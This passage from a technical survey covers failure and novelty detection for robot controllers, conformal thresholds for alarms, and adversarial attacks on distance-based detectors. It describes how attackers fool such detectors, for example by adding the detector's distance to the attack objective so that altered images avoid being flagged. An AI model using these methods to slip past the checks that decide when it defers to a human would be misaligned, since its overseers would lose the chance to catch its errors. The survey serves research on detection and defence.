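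The threshold for asking the expert for help has to be chosen before the expert is available. Danesh and colleagues chose it by simulating the handover on the training tasks, with a deliberately undertrained agent as the novice and the real novice as the expert. The resulting threshold was usually nearly as good as one chosen by testing on the real tasks.

The second study compared 23 methods in 19 environments, and no method was best in more than three. Asking at random again beat more elaborate methods in several environments. Confidence rules significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19, whereas in CoinRun, Deep SVDD on the agent's representation had outperformed them. Both studies used Deep SVDD as their novelty detector, so they don't show how well Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance would have worked.

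Policies trained on the test tasks did much better than the practical methods in 10 environments. Danesh and colleagues conclude that a threshold on a single score is too simple a rule for deciding when to ask for help. In 15 environments, the policies trained on the test tasks did better with raw observations than with only the novice's internal signals. This suggests that the missing coin was not an isolated case, and that training an agent to do a task on its own often doesn't give it a representation that shows when it needs help.

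### Distances and learned detectors on robot arms

A vision-language-action model (VLA) controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction such as "put the cup to the upright position". In *SAFE* (2025), the researchers trained small detectors to predict from a VLA's representations whether the current run would fail, much as one trains a probe. They compared these detectors with distances that used the same successful and failed runs:

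$$s = d(e, E_{\text{succ}}) - d(e, E_{\text{fail}})$$

Here *e* is the current representation, *E*<sub>succ</sub> and *E*<sub>fail</sub> are the sets of stored representations from successful and failed runs, and *d* is the distance from *e* to each set. If *e* is 5 from the successes and 2 from the failures, the score is 3, which suggests a failure. Like the trust score for image classifiers, this score can miss an input that is far from both sets.

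The table gives the AUROC for predicting failure in simulation, averaged over four combinations of model and benchmark. The researchers held out 3 of 10 tasks in one benchmark and 1 of 4 tasks for each type of robot in the other.

| Score | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.803 | 0.675 |
| Nearest-neighbour, straight-line | 0.809 | 0.696 |
| Nearest-neighbour, cosine | 0.813 | 0.739 |
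| Learned detector, simple network | 0.814 | 0.780 |
| Learned detector, network with memory | 0.823 | 0.770 |

In one benchmark, failed runs always lasted until time ran out and successful runs ended early, so run length alone could have separated them perfectly. To prevent this, the researchers scored every run of a task at the point where that task's shortest run ended.

The distances performed nearly as well as the learned detectors on familiar tasks, but their performance fell more on unseen ones. How much it fell depended on the robot model. When the VLA π<sub>0</sub>-FAST failed, it often moved the arm into odd positions, whatever the task, and its representations clustered in one region that the researchers call a "failure zone". On its unseen tasks, cosine nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.846, matching the better learned detector. With another model and benchmark, Mahalanobis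 distance fell from 0.884 on familiar tasks to 0.528 on unseen ones.

On a real robot arm with 13 tasks, no method had an AUROC above 0.64 on the three held-out tasks. The researchers suspect these tasks varied so much that their failures had little in common.

### Learning from successful runs only

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, built FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful runs and treats anything sufficiently different from them as a failure. They avoided failure data because recording failures takes time and can break things, and no collection covers every way to fail. They tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks, such as putting a square on a peg, and on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. To create unfamiliar conditions, they raised the camera by 10 cm partway through a simulated run, or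 gave the real robot either a crumpled towel with a spatula beside it or a towel in a new colour.

The best score, logpZO, uses a network trained to turn familiar observations into random noise with a known bell-curve shape. Observations that it maps far from the centre of that noise count as unfamiliar. A simpler score is the distance from the controller's compressed image features to the nearest of 64 cluster centres in the training data. In simulation, logpZO was among the three most accurate scores in 11 of 16 comparisons, and the cluster distance was in 3. The gap was smaller on the real robot, where logpZO was in the top three in 9 of 12 comparisons and the cluster distance in 7.

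The best score in each setting averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged as failures. Someone who had to choose a score in advance should expect lower accuracy, because these averages use whichever score did best in each setting.

Alarms from logpZO usually came before a successful run would have finished. In simulation, an earlier method, which checks whether the robot's successive plans agree, usually raised its alarms after that point. However, even an alarm raised before that point can come after the robot has dropped the object.

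### Unfamiliar scenes where the robot succeeds

Treating every difference as a failure makes more sense for a robot with one task than for a general-purpose one. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) ran OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, in 1,400 simulated scenes with a changed camera angle, lighting, layout, instruction or other condition. It still succeeded in 751 of them (54%). A perfect novelty detector would have interrupted every run, including those that were going to succeed.

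Zhu and colleagues therefore use two stages. First, a classifier trained on examples of changed scenes detects whether the scene has changed, with an AUROC of 0.945. A second model then predicts failure from the type of change and the robot's movements and representations so far. After 60 of at most 220 actions, its AUROC was 0.850 with the representations and 0.791 without them. The representations therefore helped predict failure, but this model had learned from failed runs as well as successful ones.

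In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) compared novelty with disagreement between models. They fine-tuned two copies of a controller on the same data in different orders. The controller turns random noise into a movement over several small steps, and their score measures how differently the two copies would adjust the movement at each step. For example, a pan in the background makes a scene novel, but the copies may still agree on how to pick up a bowl.

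Across simulated and real tasks, disagreement had a balanced accuracy of 72%, 8 points above logpZO, the best alternative. The difference was largest on successful runs. Disagreement wrongly flagged 19% of them, compared with 42% for logpZO and 46% for another novelty detector. The two-copy version needed extra computation, which made each decision on the real robot take about 1.5 times as long.

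### Warnings that come before the failure

To test whether warnings come early enough, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, marked when the failure began in failed runs from a collection of 3,180. They define this moment as the first obvious mistake, or the point where progress has stalled so badly that someone needs to step in. A warning counts as early only if it comes by then.

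Many detectors learn from whole failed runs, including everything after the mistake. They can learn to recognise a cup already on the floor, which doesn't help prevent the fall. In *SAFE*'s real-robot examples, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from its gripper, although *SAFE* argues that its method can detect some failures before they happen. The CoinRun agent that asked for help at the right-hand wall also asked too late.

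Podolinsky and colleagues removed everything after the failure from the training data, so their detector had to learn from the steps leading up to it. This improved early detection by up to 30% over the strongest learned alternative at the same false positive rates. The detector also predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp, which could help a mentor or a backup system choose a correction.

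### How conformal prediction sets a threshold

All these scores need a threshold, and most of the robot studies set it by conformal prediction. The simplest version, as in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), uses the highest score in each run. Suppose a developer records 99 successful runs, sorts their highest scores from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold at the 95th. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when added to the list. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

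The argument assumes only that the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. It holds regardless of the shape of the data or the quality of the score.

*SAFE* and FAIL-Detect let the threshold vary during the run, because scores may normally rise at a difficult moment such as a grasp. At each step, they set the threshold to the average score of successful calibration runs plus a margin, which is wide enough for the desired share of those runs to stay below the threshold throughout. This threshold may be mistimed if new conditions slow the robot down, because its 50th step may then belong to a different stage of the task than the 50th step of the calibration runs. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a constant threshold.

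This guarantee limits only false alarms, so a detector that never raises an alarm satisfies it. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore also use failed runs and look for a threshold that meets two targets with high confidence, one for false alarms and one for the share of failures detected early.

### When the guarantee lapses

The guarantee no longer holds if the robot's new runs differ systematically from the calibration runs, for example because its parts have worn or its sensors have drifted. An agent most needs a novelty score in these conditions. If a new lamp made every image less familiar, so that half of all successful runs had a highest score above the old threshold, the false positive rate would be 50% instead of the 5% the developer set. A change that lowered the scores would make the detector miss more failures.

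Researchers often calibrate alarm thresholds on familiar tasks and test them on unseen ones, where, as *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) acknowledges, exchangeability holds only approximately. In *SAFE*, the share of successful runs that raised no alarm fell below the target on three of five benchmarks. The failure was more severe on Xu and colleagues' real robot, where, with thresholds set on ordinary runs, most of their scores did worse in the changed scenes and some flagged nearly every successful run. Some of those runs were slow or jerky, so the alarms had some justification.

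Calibrating on successful runs from the changed scene helped, but it requires letting the robot try the task there first. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) instead prepares for likely changes by adding objects to the scene or rewording the instruction, then using the resulting runs for both training and calibration. For one controller on a real robot, this raised the average F1 from 0.41 to 0.54. Always predicting failure would have scored 0.73, because most of the runs failed. The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee and may not help with kinds of change they didn't include.

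Podolinsky and colleagues measured how often the guarantee held on unseen tasks, counting only trials in which calibration had found a threshold that met both targets. The false-alarm rate stayed within its target in 40% to 86% of these trials, depending on the setting, compared with 0% to 21% for other methods.

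## How adversarial examples break distance measures

A new lamp or a worn part changes a robot's inputs by accident, but people can also change an input on purpose and choose the change that does the most damage. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and deliberately to cause a mistake. In *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), for example, an altered photograph of a dolphin gets the label "camera".

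An attacker can defeat a distance check in three ways. They can alter a familiar input so that its representation lands among those of another class, alter an unfamiliar input so that its representation lands among familiar ones, or change what an input shows without moving its representation. In each case the measured distance is small, so the agent acts when it should ask for help.

### Why small changes are enough

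A feature might be a weighted sum of the 10,000 pixels in a 100-by-100 image, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each pixel by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 is hard to see. If the direction of each change is random, each pixel adds or subtracts 0.0001, most of these contributions cancel, and the feature typically changes by about 0.01. Raising the pixels with positive weights and lowering the others instead makes every contribution positive, so the feature rises by 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1.0.

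With *n* inputs, weights of size *m* and changes of size ε, changes aligned with the weights add up to ε*mn*, while random changes add up to about ε*m*√*n*. The attacker's advantage over chance is therefore a factor of √*n*, which grows with the number of pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed this as the main reason neural networks are vulnerable in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. An attacker finds the right direction for each pixel by computing the gradient of a score, which shows whether raising that pixel would raise or lower the score. This works for any score that varies smoothly with the pixels, including a Mahalanobis distance.

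In one of their experiments, a network that read handwritten digits misread 89.4% of digits with aligned changes. Training it on digits with random noise left the error rate between 86% and 90%, while training it on digits with aligned changes reduced the rate to 17.9%. A detector's good results on noisy images are therefore weak evidence that it will detect attacks of the same size.

The sum above shows how invisible changes can add up to a large one, but it doesn't fully explain what happens in deep networks, because they are not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found them less linear in the attacker's direction than in random directions.

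### A familiar image that lands among another class

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, attacked the representation directly. They took a source image and an unrelated "guide" image, then looked for an image that was nearly identical to the source but had the guide's representation:

$$\min_I \lVert \phi_k(I) - \phi_k(I_g) \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert I - I_s \rVert_\infty < \delta$$

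Here φ<sub>k</sub>(*I*) is the representation of image *I* at layer *k*, *I*<sub>s</sub> is the source and *I*<sub>g</sub> is the guide. The condition keeps every colour value within δ of its value in the source. δ was usually 10 on a scale of 255, which caused almost no visible distortion, and people could see no trace of the guide.

The objective doesn't include class labels, but the predicted labels changed anyway. With 100 random pairs of photographs, CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network, gave 95% of the altered images the guide's label and none the source's. On five other networks, 97% to 100% got the guide's label.

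At a late layer with 4,096 numbers, the altered image was on average 12% as far from the guide image as the source image was. In 71% of the CaffeNet tests, the altered image had the same three nearest neighbours as the guide. Only 8% of the altered images were closer to their source than two images of the source's class usually are to each other.

To see whether the representations of such images were odd in some other way that a detector could catch, Sabour and colleagues compared each one with the guide's natural neighbours. They checked how well it fitted the local spread of the data, and whether the directions from it to nearby points were typical. The altered images looked ordinary on both tests, whereas adversarial examples optimised only to change the label fitted the surrounding data poorly. A novelty score may therefore miss attacks that target the representation, even if it catches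 those that target only the label.

The linear explanation does not seem to account for these images. When the researchers replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source, the result always stayed at least 80% as far from the guide as the source was. Networks with suitably chosen random weights were about as easy to manipulate at the late layer as the trained network, so the architecture may be partly responsible.

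The attack requires access to the network, and its effect carries over only partly to other networks. On average, other networks misclassified 54% of the altered images, but they usually didn't give them the guide's label. The attack also worked less reliably on hand-drawn characters and low-resolution images.

### An unfamiliar image that looks familiar

Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, attacked some of the best novelty detectors of the time. The familiar images came from CIFAR-100 and the new ones from CIFAR-10. Using Mahalanobis distance, a large vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 separated the two with an AUROC of 0.980, slightly better than the human benchmark of about 0.96.

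Fort then altered 128 of the new images to lower their novelty scores. One aeroplane photograph's score fell from about 2,800, typical of new images, to about 600. Familiar images typically scored about 1,000, so the altered photograph scored as more familiar than most of them. The table gives the AUROC when no colour value changes by more than 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record.

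| Score | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.980 | 0.413 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.971 | 0.718 |
| Highest output probability | 0.943 | 0.275 |
| CLIP, given the class names | 0.947 | below 0.10 |

CLIP is a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text, and the detector compared each image with the names of familiar and unfamiliar classes. The AUROC fell below 0.5 for every score except the relative distance, so the altered images tended to score as more familiar than the familiar images.

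The relative distance withstood the attack best, and averaging the scores of several detectors also helped. Fort used a simple attack, and a stronger one might have lowered all these figures further. On the other hand, the set-up may have favoured the attacker, because Fort enlarged the images from 32 pixels wide to 384 before the attack, which let it adjust 442,368 numbers instead of 3,072. He found detectors harder to fool at lower resolution, as the √*n* advantage would suggest.

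The same method can make a familiar image look new. Fort raised the score of a familiar photograph of a crab from about 1,000 to about 2,800 with a similarly small change. An attacker could use this to make a system defer to its mentor on so many ordinary inputs that the mentor has no time for the unusual ones.

### A changed image whose representation stays put

The attacks by Sabour and Fort exploit networks that react too strongly to changes people can't see, but networks can also miss changes that people find obvious. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) studied this second failure in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, using an invertible network, which discards no information and can be run backwards to recover an image from its representation.

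The network's last layer has as many numbers as the image. For ImageNet, the first 1,000 are the scores of the 1,000 classes, and the classifier ignores the rest. Jacobsen and colleagues took the class scores from one image and the ignored numbers from another, and ran the network backwards on the combination. The resulting image looked like the second one but had exactly the class scores of the first. They could make images this way that combined nearly any content with any set of class scores.

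Their network was about as accurate as ResNet-18, a standard network of that period. It misclassified 29.5% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18. ResNet-152, a larger standard network, can't run backwards, but the researchers used optimisation to find similar images for it, with nearly the same class scores.

A distance computed from the class scores is zero for such a pair of images, so no threshold can separate them. A distance that included the ignored numbers would be greater than zero. On handwritten digits, a second classifier trained only on the ignored numbers recognised the digits better than the original did. The network had kept the information, but training had not required the classifier to use it.

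The researchers showed how this can happen by adding a shortcut to images of handwritten digits. In one version, the position of a single extra pixel revealed which digit the image showed. A standard network learned to read these images without error, but misread 74% of them when the researchers removed the pixel. In another version, the texture of the background revealed the digit, and the error rate rose to 88% when the researchers paired textures with digits at random.

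To reduce the problem, they trained a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored numbers, and penalised the network when that classifier succeeded. With the invertible network, errors fell from 57% to 35% for the missing pixel and from 74% to 60% for the shuffled textures, so the network still relied heavily on the shortcut in both cases.

The imaginary antibiotic agent had the same weakness, because its representation left out a patient's allergy. The patient exposed this gap by chance, but an attacker can search for such gaps. An upper limit on how much the encoder stretches distances guards against the attacks of Sabour and Fort, and a lower limit on how much it shrinks them guards against those of Jacobsen and colleagues, so a defence must enforce both limits to block both kinds of attack.

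### What happened to distance-based defences

Several groups proposed using distances to detect adversarial examples. They expected an attack to push an image's representation measurably away from those of natural images. Lee and colleagues presented their Mahalanobis detector as a way to detect both adversarial and novel inputs. Papernot and McDaniel's deep *k*-nearest neighbours checks at every layer whether an image's neighbours support the predicted label. Ma and colleagues (2018) used local intrinsic dimensionality, on the theory that the data around altered images spread in unusually many directions.

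The reported results were impressive, but most of the tests used attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. A fairer test lets the attacker optimise against the detector too. The attacker's objective then has one term for getting the wrong label and another for keeping the detection score low, and the attacker can use the gradient to improve both.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) bypassed ten recent detectors and concluded that the properties thought to distinguish adversarial examples were not intrinsic to them. Many of the detectors failed even against attackers who knew nothing about them.

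Distance-based defences were also vulnerable. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated local intrinsic dimensionality, among other defences. The title refers to defences that seem strong only because they make the gradient hard for an attacker to use. Deep *k*-nearest neighbours also gives an attacker no gradient to follow, because the set of nearest neighbours changes in sudden jumps. In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019), Sitawarin and Wagner replaced the jumps with a smooth approximation, and their attack was considerably more effective than earlier ones.

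### The state of detection in 2025 and 2026

Later work has not solved the problem. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) notes that the experiments in OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark for novelty detectors, leave out adversarial robustness, so a detector can rank at the top without being tested against attacks. The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) calls the gap between detectors' performance on clean and altered data a significant safety concern for medical diagnosis and self-driving cars.

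*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) is the clearest recent test. Borji altered images so heavily that people could rarely recognise them, while the network kept its original label with almost complete confidence. In a small pilot, five people recognised 85% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 9% of the heavily altered ones, while the network kept its label on all of the latter. An agent should defer on such an image, since nothing a person would recognise supports its answer.

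Scores based on the network's output flagged none of these images. Mahalanobis distance flagged all of them, at a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary images. It also caught 98% of conventional adversarial examples. Distance can therefore be very good at catching an attacker who doesn't know it is being used.

Borji then let the attacker take the detector into account by minimising

$$\text{loss}(x') + \lambda\, d(x')$$

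where the loss is low when the network keeps its label, *d*(*x'*) is the Mahalanobis distance of the altered image, and λ sets how much the attacker cares about it. The size of the change stayed about the same throughout.

| λ | Network keeps its label | Detector flags the image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 0% |
| 1 | 11% | 0% |

Even the smallest weight defeated the detector completely, with no disadvantage to the attacker. A second detector that Borji fitted on different images also missed the adversarial examples, so the attacker doesn't need the detector's exact settings. Because both detectors used the network's representations, the attacker still needs the network.

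Other distance measures did not solve the problem. When an attack targeted two layers at once, every version of Mahalanobis distance that Borji tested failed to flag any of the adversarial images. Nearest-neighbour distance, measured by angle, never flagged the images, even when the attacker wasn't trying to evade it. On a small vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance detected only 43% to 50% of the images even before the attacker adapted to it.

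A distance measure can also fail against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) tested whether Mahalanobis distance could pick out fake photographs altered to fool a deepfake detector. In one detector's representations, the AUROC was 0.515, barely better than guessing. Genuine photographs saved with JPEG compression almost always had larger distances than the altered fakes. A threshold would therefore have flagged ordinary compressed photographs before the attacks, much as MOOD's distance flagged harmless Swahili conversations before insecure code.

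Deliberate evasion is also a problem for defences that read language models' representations, as *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) shows for one published example.

### Training and proofs

The most established defence is adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data to teach the network to classify them correctly. It has withstood repeated attempts to break it, but it gives only partial protection. On CIFAR-10 images that an ordinary network classified perfectly, Borji's adversarially trained version was right on 74%. A standard attack using small changes reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to zero and the adversarially trained one's to 45%. Adversarial training gave no protection against Borji's large changes, and adding the distance to the attack's objective evaded the detector on this network too.

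Researchers have also applied the idea to novelty detection. *Don't Collapse Your Features* describes ALOE, which trains on attacked versions of both familiar and unfamiliar examples so that the system learns to separate the two groups. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2024) presents a method meant to make the representation itself more stable.

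Another option combines a robust network with nearest neighbours. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019), a follow-up by Sitawarin and Wagner, points out that a network trained to ignore small changes has trouble separating similar images from different classes. The output of a nearest-neighbour rule can change abruptly between two stored examples, so they use the robust network only to compute representations, then classify those by their nearest neighbours. This helps only if the robust network still represents similar images from different classes differently.

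Adversarial training still leaves a model open to attacks that nobody has tried. A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no change below a given size can fool it on a particular input. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein developed such proofs for novelty detection in *Certifiably adversarially robust detection of out-of-distribution data* (2020), which the survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) covers.

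A proof usually covers only some inputs and only small changes. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) cites a certified detector for attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers. It could guarantee that the system would correctly classify or reject an image in 37% of cases for changes of up to 8/255, and in 32% for changes of up to 16/255. A certificate doesn't cover changes larger than its limit, such as Borji's.

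### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Detecting an attack seems easier than undoing it, because a detector only has to notice that something is wrong. Tramèr proved that the advantage is small. Suppose a detector works for changes up to size ε. It labels the original image correctly, and it either rejects every altered version within ε or labels it correctly. One can then build a classifier that never rejects anything and is correct for changes up to ε/2:

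1. Run the detector on the altered image, and use its label if it gives one.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and use that image's label.

The search always succeeds because the detector accepts the original image, which is within ε/2 of the altered image. Any image the search finds is also within ε/2 of the altered image, so it is within ε of the original, where the detector never gives a wrong label.

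Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender repeats every bit three times, the receiver can detect two flipped bits in a group of three but correct only one.

The search would take far too long in practice, so the result is useful mainly for checking whether a claim is plausible. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier much more robust than any known at the time. Lee and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 implied at least 81% accuracy under changes of up to 10/255, when the best robust classifier reached 59%. For local intrinsic dimensionality on handwritten digits, the implied accuracy was at least 99%, compared with 72% for the best robust classifier. Either these detectors were an unrecognized breakthrough, or the tests had been too weak. Stronger attacks later broke several of them.

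Tramèr accepts that nobody knows whether unlimited computation might make robust classification easy. If it did, the classifiers implied by his theorem would be unremarkable. But his construction needs no more training data than the detector does, and the evidence suggests that data limits robustness more than computation does. The certified defences also fit his theorem. The best certified classifier could guarantee a correct answer for 39% of images under perturbations of up to 4/255, close to the certified detector's 37% at twice that size.

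This means that an agent with a mentor to defer to can withstand attacks roughly twice as large as it could alone. The reverse construction suggests that the agent would defer whenever some image within ε/2 of the current one would get a different label. It would therefore also defer on unaltered images near a boundary between classes.

Tramèr's theorem applies to altered versions of familiar images, which have a correct label to recover. An unfamiliar image altered to look familiar to the model, as in Fort's experiment, may belong to no known class, so the theorem doesn't establish how hard such an image is to detect.

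### The corrupted oracle

In Plaut and colleagues' 2024 model, the theorem about asking for help holds even when an adversary chooses each input after seeing everything the agent has done so far, if the mentor's policy belongs to a class with finite Littlestone dimension. The adversary chooses only the inputs, though, and the theorem assumes the distances between them are correct. If a novelty detector supplies those distances, these attacks can make them wrong.

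Suppose the agent that reads X-rays has stored "leave it" for a scan with a 4 mm spot, and it then receives a scan with a 9 mm spot that needs a biopsy. Leaving the larger spot untreated would add 30 percentage points of risk. If the two scans' representations are 5 units apart, local generalization holds for this pair when *L* is at least 0.3/5 = 0.06. If an attacker alters the new scan as Sabour and colleagues did, moving its representation to within 0.01 of the stored one, *L* must be at least 0.3/0.01 = 30. The theorem is still true, but its limit on added risk is proportional to *L*, so the limit becomes 500 times weaker and is no longer useful.

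The agent's default learner would offer little protection if it used the same representation, because the same alteration would mislead both the learner and the distance check. The learner would treat the altered scan like the 4 mm case and propose leaving the spot alone. The distance check would then find a nearby stored case in which the mentor did the same.

The random questions are harder to defeat because they don't depend on distance. If asked, a human mentor would still see the 9 mm spot, since the alteration is nearly invisible, and would recommend a biopsy. But the agent is meant to ask less and less often. With the 2024 paper's settings of one dimension and a million rounds, it asks at random in a tenth of the rounds, so nine in ten such attacks would succeed. Even after a random question, the stored 4 mm case would support leaving such a spot alone.

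An attacker can also inflate distances, as Fort did with the crab. The limit on the number of questions depends on how widely the inputs spread, so inflated distances can make the agent ask far more often than it needs to. Asking too often is safer than acting on bad advice, but it uses up the mentor's time.

If distance were measured directly between pixels, an invisible alteration could not move an image far. The altered scan would stay close to the original 9 mm scan and about as far from the 4 mm scan as before. But pixel distance is a poor guide to what an image shows, and pixel space has so many dimensions that the agent would have to ask about almost everything.
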